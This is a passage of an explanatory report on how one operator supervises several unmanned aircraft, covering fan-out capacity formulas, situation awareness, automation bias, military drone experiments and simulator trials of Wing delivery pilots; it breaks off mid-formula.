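# One Operator, Several Aircraft: Supervising Unmanned Aircraft from the Ground or from Another Cockpit

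## Supervising several aircraft, or supervising from a cockpit: the basics

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Either a person flies it by radio, or its own software flies it while a person watches. Armed forces use drones to observe and to strike, companies use them to deliver parcels, and entertainment firms fly them in formation for light shows. The operator is the person responsible for one or more drones, whatever that person's job title.

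Traditionally, each drone has had at least one operator to itself. This report covers two other arrangements: a single operator supervising several aircraft, and an operator directing drones from the cockpit of a crewed aircraft (one with at least one pilot on board) instead of from a ground station. An operator may also do both at once.

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, shows the ordinary arrangement, in which two people share the work of operating one aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when required. A team near the battlefield handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. *Rise of the Reaper*,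 in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a pilot's station with joysticks that imitate a throttle and stick, a keyboard, screens for chat with several levels of command, and a voice or text connection to troops on the ground, so a good part of the work is communicating with other people.

### From one aircraft to several

The effect of giving a pilot more aircraft depends on which parts of the flying the pilot still has to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model with three nested control loops. The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable. The middle loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost loop is the mission, which includes decisions such as which building to watch. Checking that the aircraft is healthy applies to all three loops. Flight control takes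 the most attention, so an operator who has to steer one drone has little left for a second.

The solution is supervisory control, in which the operator sets tasks for automation, watches it work and steps in when needed, instead of steering by hand. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for engineering and operations, describes the same division of labor, with people handling intent, constraints, exceptions and authorization, and the aircraft handling motion and coordination that cannot wait for a person.

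Fan-out is the estimated number of vehicles that one operator can handle at once, but "handle" can mean very different things. Porat and colleagues began with five experienced military operators who only had to monitor the health of their aircraft. With a paper checklist and a screen that showed one drone at a time, each operator needed about five minutes to check a single aircraft and could not imagine monitoring more than the five already assigned. The researchers then put all the aircraft on screen together and added warning indicators, and operators spotted most faults within seconds. In a later version, with one status icon per aircraft on a map, operators managed 15 to 17 aircraft.

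Operators could actively use the cameras on far fewer aircraft than they could monitor. Porat and colleagues asked ten operators to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Seven gave up before the scenarios ended. Better tools later made three drones workable for a simpler watching task, but with four video feeds some operators stopped looking at one. These studies tested small groups of experts in a simulator, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between about 15 aircraft monitored and about three actively used is too wide for those limits to explain.

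### From the ground station to the cockpit

An operator can also supervise the same number of drones from the cockpit of another aircraft. In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed and unmanned aircraft work together, with the crew directing the unmanned ones. The drones can carry sensors and weapons into danger while the crew stays farther back. The US Air Force is developing its collaborative combat aircraft, which are jet-powered combat drones, to work with crewed fighters in this way.

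*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display designed at the German Aerospace Center for pilots who supervise drones from their own cockpits. Planning software proposes what each drone should do. The pilot monitors the current plan, chooses between alternatives and changes a proposal if necessary. Because the pilot has other tasks too, the display normally shows only a map, the plan's expected chance of success, and colored icons for matters such as timing and risk. Engine and hydraulic details appear when the pilot asks for them. In one example, a newly discovered missile site near an airfield lowers the current plan's expected chance of success, and the software shows two alternatives side by side. Fighter pilots helped develop the concept, but Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the finished display with them.

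Supervising from the ground has its own handicaps. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of U.S. Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, lists control delays that can reach two seconds or more, interrupted or noisy data, narrow camera views and too many displays. The operator also cannot hear or feel the aircraft. Supervising drones from a cockpit does not restore those cues, because the pilot hears and feels only his or her own aircraft.

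| | Ground station | Cockpit of a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | Room for several: video, maps, aircraft data, chat | Little room, shared with the displays for the pilot's own aircraft |
| Attention left over from other duties | Most of it, since the drones are the job | Whatever flying and surviving leave free |
| Exposure to danger | Low; the crew may be on another continent | Higher, even if the drones go in front |
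| Delay and reach of the link | A satellite link reaches over the horizon but can add seconds of delay | Direct radio to nearby drones can be quicker but has a shorter reach |
| Help from colleagues | Sensor operator, coordinator, analysts and commanders | Other crew members if there are any, and planning software |

The operator sees and commands a drone through a radio or satellite connection, and either can fail. This failure is called lost link, and the drone can then do only what its software can manage without the operator.

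### Situation awareness and workload

An operator supervising aircraft has to know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness and divide it into three levels. Suppose one drone's fuel reading drops faster than planned. Noticing the drop is perception, level 1. Realizing that the aircraft is flying into a headwind is understanding, level 2. Foreseeing that it will not get home unless it turns back now is level 3. An operator who has every number on the screen may still not reach levels 2 and 3.

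More aircraft make all three levels harder. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes how the operator has to switch attention between single drones and the whole mission. Many control stations show camera feeds, data panels and flat maps separately, so the operator has to combine them mentally. The operator also has to work out which way each drone is facing before telling it where to move.

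A drone may be harder to monitor than a car. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch a simulated self-driving car or a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. Hazards could approach the drone from above and below, but they could also come from 14 positions instead of the car's eight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of height from the effect of having more positions to watch. A vest that vibrated to signal a hazard's direction raised awareness ratings without raising workload, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from having to take in all the information visually.

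Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention, thought, senses and hands. Too much of it causes problems, and so does too little. According to the U.S. Air Force, a person's vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. When Porat and colleagues gave two drones to a team of two, the team found the mission so calm that it was boring, while a single operator with the same two drones called it challenging but manageable. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review of remote work with autonomous vehicles, also raises concerns about too little workload during shifts when the vehicles rarely need help.

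In airliners, automation has often removed work from the quiet cruise phase and added it during takeoff and landing, a pattern known as the irony of automation. A drone supervisor's workload is similarly uneven, with long stretches of nothing to do and then a sudden problem that needs full attention immediately.

### The ladder of delegation

The U.S. Air Force distinguishes four levels of supervisory control, in which the operator steers (manual), sets waypoints (programmable), assigns a task (playbook) or states a goal (goal-based). Workload should generally fall with each step from manual to goal-based control, but the operator also loses some awareness of the operation. One example is a drone that has to find a stolen truck.

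An operator who steers the aircraft commands every turn and has a fair chance of noticing when it stops responding properly. With waypoints, the operator marks points on a map and the autopilot flies between them, so the operator no longer sees the small corrections. If the aircraft develops a fault, the autopilot may compensate for it and keep the track on the map straight.

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested this effect with 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator. Ice slowly weakened the controls of a small twin-engine airplane. Eight pilots noticed only when the airplane began to stall when using the autopilot, compared with two when flying by hand. The average difference in detection time was about eight seconds, just short of statistical significance. A gradual engine failure produced no difference,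 probably because it showed on the gauges and pilots on autopilot could read them. Six of the eight pilots who noticed the icing late on autopilot did not have their hands on the control column, which moved as the autopilot worked. A remote operator normally has no such column to feel, so any problem the autopilot masks has to appear on a display.

Next, the operator assigns a task, such as searching a valley. The software draws the route, perhaps from a playbook of preset behaviors. The operator no longer sees the reasons for each turn, so a sensible detour can look identical to a navigation error. Lining up several tasks in advance lowers awareness further, because the operator has no part in the switch from one task to the next.

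At the highest level of automation, the operator gives several drones a shared goal, such as finding the truck. The software decides which drone searches where and when to abandon an area, and the operator no longer sees the alternatives it rejected either. People generally find it easier to stay aware of the situation when automation gathers information or carries out actions than when it generates the options and picks one. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the broader pattern an automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation becomes, the less operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over.

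Designers can restore some of this by showing the software's current goal, its assumptions and its next intended action. The U.S. Air Force also advises designers to automate only where necessary, and at the lowest level that will do. That advice is hard to reconcile with giving each operator more aircraft, which requires higher levels of automation.

### Approval, veto and misplaced trust

A separate choice is whether the machine needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human in the loop, which researchers often call management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, often called management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. In the version of management by exception that Porat and colleagues describe, the operator has a limited time to object, so an operator who is busy with another drone has in effect agreed.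 Being "out of the loop", however, usually means that the operator has lost track of events and is slow to notice and diagnose problems.

Porat and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which management by consent worked better than both manual control and management by exception when one operator ran several simulated vehicles. However, each request for consent takes some of the operator's time, and consent protects against mistakes only if the operator checks the proposal.

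People often rely too heavily on automated systems and do not check them, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an error of commission in simulated airline flights. Experimenters reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine when a false fire message appeared.

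In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors among students performing simplified flight tasks. An automated aid missed six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always right. The group with the aid still did better over all 100 events, so a control station designer who removed the aid to eliminate the bias would make overall performance worse.

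Complacency, in which a person stops checking because the automation usually works, is closely related to automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, which resembles complacency, from strong automation bias. A pilot who shuts down the engine without looking at the other fire indicators shows the weak form, while a pilot who sees that those indicators are normal and shuts it down anyway shows the strong form. A clearer display may help the pilot who never looked, but it will do much less for the one who looked and still deferred to the machine.

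Supervising several drones makes both more likely, because each extra aircraft leaves the operator less time to check the others. Cummings and Mitchell found evidence of automation bias among operators who managed multiple drones by exception.

### Three limits on the operator

Three limits can contribute to an operator's failure to prevent an accident. They call for different remedies, so it is not enough to ask whether the operator was paying attention.

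One is what the operator can perceive. With the neglected fourth video feed, the information was on the screen but nobody was looking at it. In other cases the information never reaches the screen, because no sensor collects it or the link has dropped.

The number of aircraft an operator can supervise also depends on what the operator can decide in time. Porat and colleagues gave operators graphs of how each health reading had changed, and the operators traced faults to their source much faster than before. But the investigations used up their time, so they could supervise only about ten aircraft, fewer than before.

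The last is which commands the system accepts. A control station built around tasks and goals may offer no way to steer a single drone. An operator might see an aircraft drifting toward a crane and know at once that it should climb, but be unable to save it because the only available commands are to continue the mission or to land.

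## How many aircraft one operator can handle: a capacity formula and its tests

According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in 2003 to estimate how many identical ground robots one person could run at once. The estimate uses two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore performance to that level, including the time to work out what is wrong.

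Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a drone flies acceptably for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. During those 120 seconds the operator can serve six other drones for 20 seconds each. Together with the first drone, that makes seven. In general:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

With the numbers above, the formula gives 120/20 + 1 = 7 aircraft. Designers can raise this to 13 with either automation that doubles the neglect time to 240 seconds or a display that halves the interaction time to 10 seconds.

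An operator with seven such drones has no time to spare, because seven 20-second interactions fill the whole 140-second cycle. People can't sustain that workload. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five of these drones would already keep an operator busy 71 percent of the time.

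### Adding the time that aircraft spend waiting

The basic formula also requires each drone to need help just as the operator finishes with the one before. In practice, requests come in clumps. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten robots practicing with a test tube would keep a shared operator busy only 31 percent of the time. The paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can come at once or how long a robot might wait. If the robots needed help at random moments, independently of each other, roughly a quarter of new alerts would come while the operator was busy with another robot.

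Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula. An aircraft that needs help may wait for three reasons:

- The operator is already dealing with it but has to get reoriented, understand the problem and decide what to do. This is interaction waiting time (WTI), and it is already part of the interaction time.
- The operator is busy with another aircraft, so this one waits in a queue (WTQ).
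- The operator has not noticed that the aircraft needs help. This is waiting time from a loss of situation awareness (WTSA), and it can last from seconds to minutes.

The waiting that falls outside the interaction is the sum of the queues and the unnoticed problems, where X is the number of queues that build up and Y is the number of periods in which lost awareness causes a wait:

WT = Σ WTQᵢ (i = 1 to X) + Σ WTSAⱼ (j = 1 to Y)

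The revised formula is then:

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

The notation IT(WTI) means that interaction time includes interaction waiting time, not that the two are multiplied. If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds before every interaction, fan-out falls from seven to 120/40 + 1 = 4. To restore it to seven, engineers would have to double the neglect time to 240 seconds, so a fairly short wait can cancel out a large improvement in automation.

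Cummings and Mitchell count waiting time against the operator's capacity, even though an aircraft in a queue takes up none of the operator's time, because the aircraft performs below the acceptable level while it waits. Their fan-out is therefore closer to the number of aircraft one person can keep performing acceptably than to the number that would keep that person fully occupied. They present it as an upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

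The revised formula is circular, however, because it estimates how many aircraft an operator can handle from waiting times that depend on the number of aircraft. More aircraft make longer queues, so waiting times measured with four drones will probably be too short to use in an estimate for eight.

### The experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulated attack on air defenses. Each participant supervised four identical drones, which started with routes and targets already assigned. They had to keep the drones on schedule, change plans when threats or targets changed, and answer questions from a simulated commander. The 12 participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with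 seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

The researchers compared four levels of automation, with three participants at each:

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as a table of text, with the next expected action |
| Passive | Showed the same schedule as color-coded timelines |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to relieve them |
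| Superactive | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. The waiting they caused averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds for queues. In typical cases, a drone circled because the participant had forgotten to arm and fire, or it flew into a threat area and the participant did not try to redirect it.

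In the harder session, adding the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was 36 percent even at the superactive level, where the software carried out the most time-critical actions. Operators at that level had little to do for each drone but still sometimes failed to notice when one needed a new plan.

Participants at the active level became absorbed in the schedule and missed problems with the drones. Cummings and Mitchell had expected this level to be among the best for awareness, because participants would be interacting with the drones constantly. When participants had no other task, they kept trying to remove every busy period the software predicted, and following one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict. The recommendations were meant to reduce workload, but they gave participants another task that competed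 with watching the aircraft. Long queues formed late in the session, and by the revised formula, participants could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

These results are better evidence for the kinds of waiting than for the exact percentages. Only three people were tested at each level, and differences in unnoticed problems between the four levels were not statistically significant overall. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time. The researchers recorded lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the participant was inactive, so they may have counted people who were silently thinking about a problem as having missed it.

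### Why switching between aircraft costs time

When an operator turns from one drone to another, they spend the first seconds working out where the second drone is, which way it is facing, what it was supposed to be doing and what has changed since they last looked. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could tell from mouse clicks when a participant selected a drone, but not when the participant had understood its situation, so they could not measure how much of the interaction time went to reorientation.

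Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an Air Force Research Laboratory attempt to make switching between drones easier. Normally, the picture from one drone's camera instantly replaces the picture from another's. The laboratory tried an animated transition in which the view rose from the first drone, showed the wider area from about 12,000 feet above the second, and then descended to the second drone's camera. This delayed the new picture by several seconds, but participants made better decisions about where to point the second camera because they had seen its surroundings first. An instant change of picture can therefore lengthen the time an operator needs to adjust to the new drone. The results favored a version that let participants look around from above before descending.

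The operator also has to remember which mode the software is in. In later experiments at the laboratory, participants first assigned new tasks to drones and then changed their routes. They performed better when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. With mixed levels, they sometimes acted on mistaken expectations of what the software would do. In another test, high automation slowed route planning because participants spent time checking a planning aid they knew was imperfect. This checking adds to interaction time, so a forecast that counts only the steps the software removes will underestimate that time.

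Designers also have to keep the newly selected aircraft from taking all of the operator's attention. An early version of *FleetScape* automatically centered, rotated and enlarged its three-dimensional map around whichever drone the pilot selected, then followed it. Pilots got to the drone faster but lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom.

### Keeping several drones clear of traffic

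*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues) describes a NASA test of how much switching between aircraft hurts performance on a task with a hard deadline. Military drone pilots flew one, three or five simulated Reapers through busy California airspace for 40 minutes at a time. They sent the drones to circle over assigned places for four or five minutes and occasionally searched for something with a camera. In each session, the researchers set six other aircraft on courses that would bring them too close to a drone unless the pilot acted.

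A detect-and-avoid system gave the pilot a yellow alert about 55 seconds before the loss of safe separation and a red alert about 25 seconds before. Colored bands showed which headings and altitudes to avoid. But the main map displayed alerts from the viewpoint of only one drone. If another drone was in danger, the pilot heard the alarm, saw a warning on that drone's status card, and had to click the card before steering the drone away.

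| | One drone | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a single threat, drone already selected | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to a single threat, another drone | n/a | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Response to the unselected drone when two were threatened at once | n/a | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Losses of safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
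| Extra time circling after a task was finished | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Switching to the threatened drone took only two or three seconds when there was a single threat. With two threats, pilots usually finished with the selected drone first and left the other for about half a minute, which used up the whole period between the yellow and red alerts. Some pilots did not notice the second threat until the red alert sounded. Only one of the three losses of separation happened because a pilot responded too slowly. In the other two, pilots returned to their route too soon.

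The much larger losses were in work that had no alarm. The pilot had to remember without a prompt when a drone had circled long enough, or when traffic had passed and the drone could go back to its route. With five drones, the average drone circled over three and a half minutes too long. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that most waiting happens because the operator hasn't noticed that an aircraft needs attention. An alarm can shorten that kind of wait if the designers have foreseen the need for one.

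Pilots still completed more tasks when they had more drones, but the number per drone fell from about three with either one drone or three to about 2.5 with five. They considered three drones about the most they could comfortably manage. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same experiment, reports that pilots' summed workload ratings rose from 32 with one drone to 66 with three and 76 with five. One pilot called five drones exhausting and recommended two-hour duty periods.

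Rorie and colleagues excluded one pilot from the safety result because that pilot responded unusually slowly and lost separation unusually often. This is reasonable for describing a typical pilot, but a regulator would also want to know how common such pilots are among those who pass training. Each session also had only one double threat and lasted 40 minutes, much less than a working shift.

### Estimates for larger fleets

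Higher numbers come from systems in which automation does more of the flying. Porat and colleagues cite work by Cummings and Guerlain in which one person could supervise up to 12 vehicles if software handled flight control and routine navigation. Cummings and Mitchell cite the same work as evidence for the 70 percent limit on how busy an operator should be. Olsen and Wood had users assign goals to simulated ground robots in a search task and found a plateau at about eight robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the gains diminished beyond that number. Olsen and Wood thought the number would depend heavily on the task.

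*FleetScape* first calculated a fan-out and then tested fleets on either side of it. In its simulated building inspection, the pilot had to relaunch drones after charging (about 5 seconds), take manual control after a satellite-navigation failure or collision warning (38 seconds), or set a new route (51 seconds). On average, each drone needed the pilot every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds at a time. Dividing the interval by the time spent gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones. This matches the basic formula if the 263 seconds include both neglect and interaction time.

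Six experienced pilots then ran seven-minute missions with five, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked what the drones were doing and what would happen next. Awareness of the drones' status averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the drop therefore occurred between five drones and 10, the calculated optimum. Self-rated workload on a ten-point scale rose from 4.2 with five drones to 5.8 with 10 and 6.3 with 15.

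Each drone covered about 40 inspection points in a fleet of five, 38 in a fleet of 10 and 32 in a fleet of 15. Part of the drop above 10 may have occurred because the drones were running out of points to inspect. The buildings had only 532 points in total, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each without repeating some. The drop therefore does not clearly show that performance declines above 10 drones.

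With five drones, some pilots improved the plan, for instance by sending drones to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15 the pilots mostly left the automation alone and dealt with alerts. The number of interactions in the formula therefore depends partly on what the operator chooses to do. If a pilot stops planning new routes, the same calculation gives a fan-out of about 22 instead of 10.6. The figure rises because the pilot has given up improving the automation's plan, not because the pilot has become more capable. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for actual flights.

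### One pilot and four Predators

The U.S. Air Force tried to have one pilot control several large drones long before most of these tests. Its multi-aircraft control system upgraded the ground station of the MQ-1 Predator, an armed drone smaller than the Reaper. DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four ship sorties* describes the first operational tests over southern Nevada, in which one pilot controlled two Predators on two successive days in September and four on the next two days.

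According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*, the pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three orbited, so the pilot did not actively fly all four at once. Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people instead of the usual four pilots and four sensor operators. The magazine also reported that Lt. Gen. Donald Hoffman, then a senior Air Force acquisition official, described a similar division of labor, in which sensor operators could handle simple jobs such as watching a site and the pilot would take over for an airstrike. At that time the Air Force had one such console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

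Multi-aircraft control was attractive because it required fewer pilots. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the U.S. Air Force reported that it was about 100 pilots short for its medium and large drones and needed to grow to more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. The plan called for an improved version of multi-aircraft control in Predator and Reaper ground stations by late fiscal year 2010.

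McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, examined whether pilots could cope with several aircraft. They built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks and checked it with pilots in the North Dakota Air National Guard. Unlike fan-out, their method allows tasks to overlap. Each task places a demand on channels such as sight, hearing and thought, and two simultaneous tasks that need the same channel add a penalty. From the pilots' comments, McGrogan and Schneider set 60 as the workload score above which performance might suffer over long periods.

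With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the modeled pilot's score stayed below 25 for 91 percent of the time. Conflicts between tasks increased rapidly once there were three aircraft. With four, the pilot was over the limit for 21 percent of the time even when all the missions were quiet. When the researchers added an event such as a strike or an emergency, scores regularly passed 100. Much of that load came from overlapping tasks and communication.

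McGrogan and Schneider also calculated how many pilots the Air Force would save if workload were no obstacle:

| Aircraft per pilot | Fewer pilots needed | Gain over the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 45 points |
| 3 | 60% | about 15 points |
| 4 | 67% | about 7 points |

The returns diminish because going from one aircraft per pilot to two halves the number of pilots needed at any moment, and no later step can save as many. Together, the two sets of results make a good case for giving each pilot two aircraft but not four, because the fourth saves few additional pilots and, in the model, overloads the remaining ones for a fifth of the time even when nothing unusual happens.

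The Air Force's public statements do not make clear whether it formally restricted multi-aircraft control, or on what grounds. In practice, only one aircraft at a time could do anything demanding. The thesis, which does not represent official policy, also describes a prototype station with a second pilot's seat, so that a pilot on call could take over one or more aircraft if a mission became difficult. The Air Force has to keep that extra pilot available, so the saving is smaller than it looks. As of 2011, according to McGrogan and Schneider, there was still no formal concept for how units would operate the system.

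Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Small uncrewed aircraft systems* reports a later, more ambitious demonstration for Air Force Special Operations Command, in which a standard crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three Reapers. The cameras no longer had an operator each, as they had in the earlier Predator tests.

### Where the formula stops working

Fan-out applies to vehicles that are alike, work independently and need the operator one after another. If each new drone brings its own separate tasks, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that effort need not grow this way when the operator can command a whole group in one interaction. One commander could direct about 100 robots this way in a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Dividing neglect time by the interaction time of a single robot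 would be a poor guide to the capacity of such a system. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* also reports tasks in which performance did not level off as the number of robots increased.

In a smaller example, Porat and colleagues linked two drones so that one positioned itself automatically relative to the other. The operator controlled only one camera at a time. Operators kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42 percent of the time with the linked pair, compared with 31 percent with a single drone. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up without being told to. The second drone made the first more useful, a benefit the fan-out formula does not include because it treats each extra drone only as an added demand on the operator.

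Cooperation between drones can also add work. In NASA's simulation, the pilot's other drones appeared as traffic on the map of the selected one, so a move that solved one conflict could in principle create another. A bigger problem is that bad weather or the loss of satellite navigation over a city can affect every aircraft in the area, so that all of them need help at once. Average neglect time over a month may still be excellent, but on the day with the longest queue, what happens to a waiting aircraft matters more than the average. A small inspection drone may be able to hover until the operator gets to it, but a fixed-wing drone on a collision course cannot wait.

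The formula also does not account for a second operator. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator who controlled all three and had extra tools, such as automatic camera patterns. The team missed fewer vehicles leaving a building (1 percent against 3 percent), but it reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half. Because only the single operator had the tools, the comparison does not isolate the effect of teamwork. Still, it suggests that two operators with three drones each may not manage six as well as adding their capacities would predict, unless someone also designs how they divide the work.

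The number of aircraft one operator can handle depends on what level of performance researchers consider acceptable. NASA's pilots could run five drones if the standard was avoiding other aircraft, but barely three if it was leaving each task on time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, therefore argue for a set of measures that covers both the main aspects of the system's performance and the limits of its people and machines.

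Even the basic formula can help check a proposed ratio. If each interaction takes 20 seconds, one operator can handle 100 aircraft only if each can fly for 33 minutes without needing help, not counting any time aircraft spend waiting for the operator. Researchers at Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing tested fleets of up to 100 drones, which needed a person far less often than a Predator does.

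## Delivery drones: one pilot and up to 100 aircraft

Wing's drones rarely need a person because software carries out the whole delivery. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, delivers small orders for retailers such as Walmart. *Wing Drone Delivery*, a company presentation (Raju, 2026), describes a drone that weighs 5.3 kg, carries about 1 kg and delivers up to 10 km away. It lowers the package on a tether, so it need not land at the customer's home. DroneXL reported in September 2026 that Wing says it has completed more than a million commercial deliveries.

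### What a Wing pilot does

Wing's operators are remote pilots in command, the US legal term for the people responsible for civil drone flights. When a customer places an order, software assigns it to a drone at one of the launch sites, which Wing calls nests, then plans the route and flies the drone out and back. Wing says that individual flights need no human interaction and that the system checks its own health, flags problems and responds to them. The pilots work in remote operations centers, including ones in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area, and oversee whole service areas instead of single aircraft.

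The pilot mainly watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes essentially two commands. The pilot can pause the system, so that no more drones leave while those already in the air finish their deliveries and return. The pilot can also, very rarely, order aircraft to land immediately. Neither command steers a single drone around a helicopter, so the software does that.

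### The simulator trials

Adams and her colleagues at Oregon State University tested whether a pilot's performance suffers with more aircraft, more launch sites or common unexpected events. Six Wing pilots took part at a Wing training facility, using the company's own delivery display and simulator. The simulated area around Dallas-Fort Worth measured 37 by 20 miles, larger than the area these pilots normally supervise.

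Each pilot had two monitors. The left one showed the drones on Wing's display, with a text weather report above. The right one showed a message channel and the crewed aircraft, tracked by the position signals they broadcast. Most of the crewed traffic was live, and the researchers added simulated aircraft to create encounters.

Every pilot flew two 60-minute trials on the same day. Three pilots began with 10 launch sites and three with 24, and all six then flew the busiest trial.

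| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Order | First trial | First trial | Second trial |
| Target number in flight | 25–30 | 25–30 | 80–100 |
| Actual average in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload as rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

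An average of 76 drones were in flight over the two weeks of testing. The average fell from about 90 in the first week to 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why. The most in flight at any moment was 96.

Each trial had six ten-minute periods, always in the same order. The first, third and fifth were routine. In the second period one simulated crewed aircraft came near the drones, and in the fourth there were two. The pilot had to pause deliveries if a crewed aircraft was below a set altitude and either inside or heading for an inner circle on the display. The researchers designed the encounters so that the pilot would need to watch the aircraft but not pause deliveries. About two minutes into the last period, the weather report changed to high winds or low clouds, and the pilot was supposed to stop deliveries for the rest of the trial.

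### How sensors became a workload score

The pilots wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and glasses that tracked their pupils, blinks and eye movements. A microphone picked up the loudness, pitch and speed of their speech, bands on both forearms measured muscle activity, and a meter on the table measured noise. After the trials, an Oregon State algorithm used these recordings to estimate seven components of workload: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech, gross motor (large body movements), fine motor and tactile. It also produced an overall score from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues classed a score below 20 as underload, 20 to 59 as normal, and 60 or more as overload.

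Average workload stayed well below 60 in every condition. Thinking and looking made up about 21 of the roughly 29 points. The score fell below 20 while the first drones were still launching, and briefly later in the busiest trial. A single crewed aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount whether the pilot had 30 drones or 76. With two crewed aircraft, having 76 drones instead of 30 raised workload very slightly, mostly in the later minutes.

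The pilots also rated each component from 1 to 7 twice in every period. The researchers converted the ratings to a percentage of the maximum, so the lowest possible score was 14.3. The average in the busiest trial was only 18.4. These pilots were at more risk of having too little to do than too much.

Adams and colleagues also built a computer model of the job to predict the pilots' workload. The modeling tool they used, IMPRINT Pro, normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. They replaced this with a logarithmic formula, because people can scan a group of objects more efficiently than they can examine each one in turn:

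w = a(1 + r ln n)

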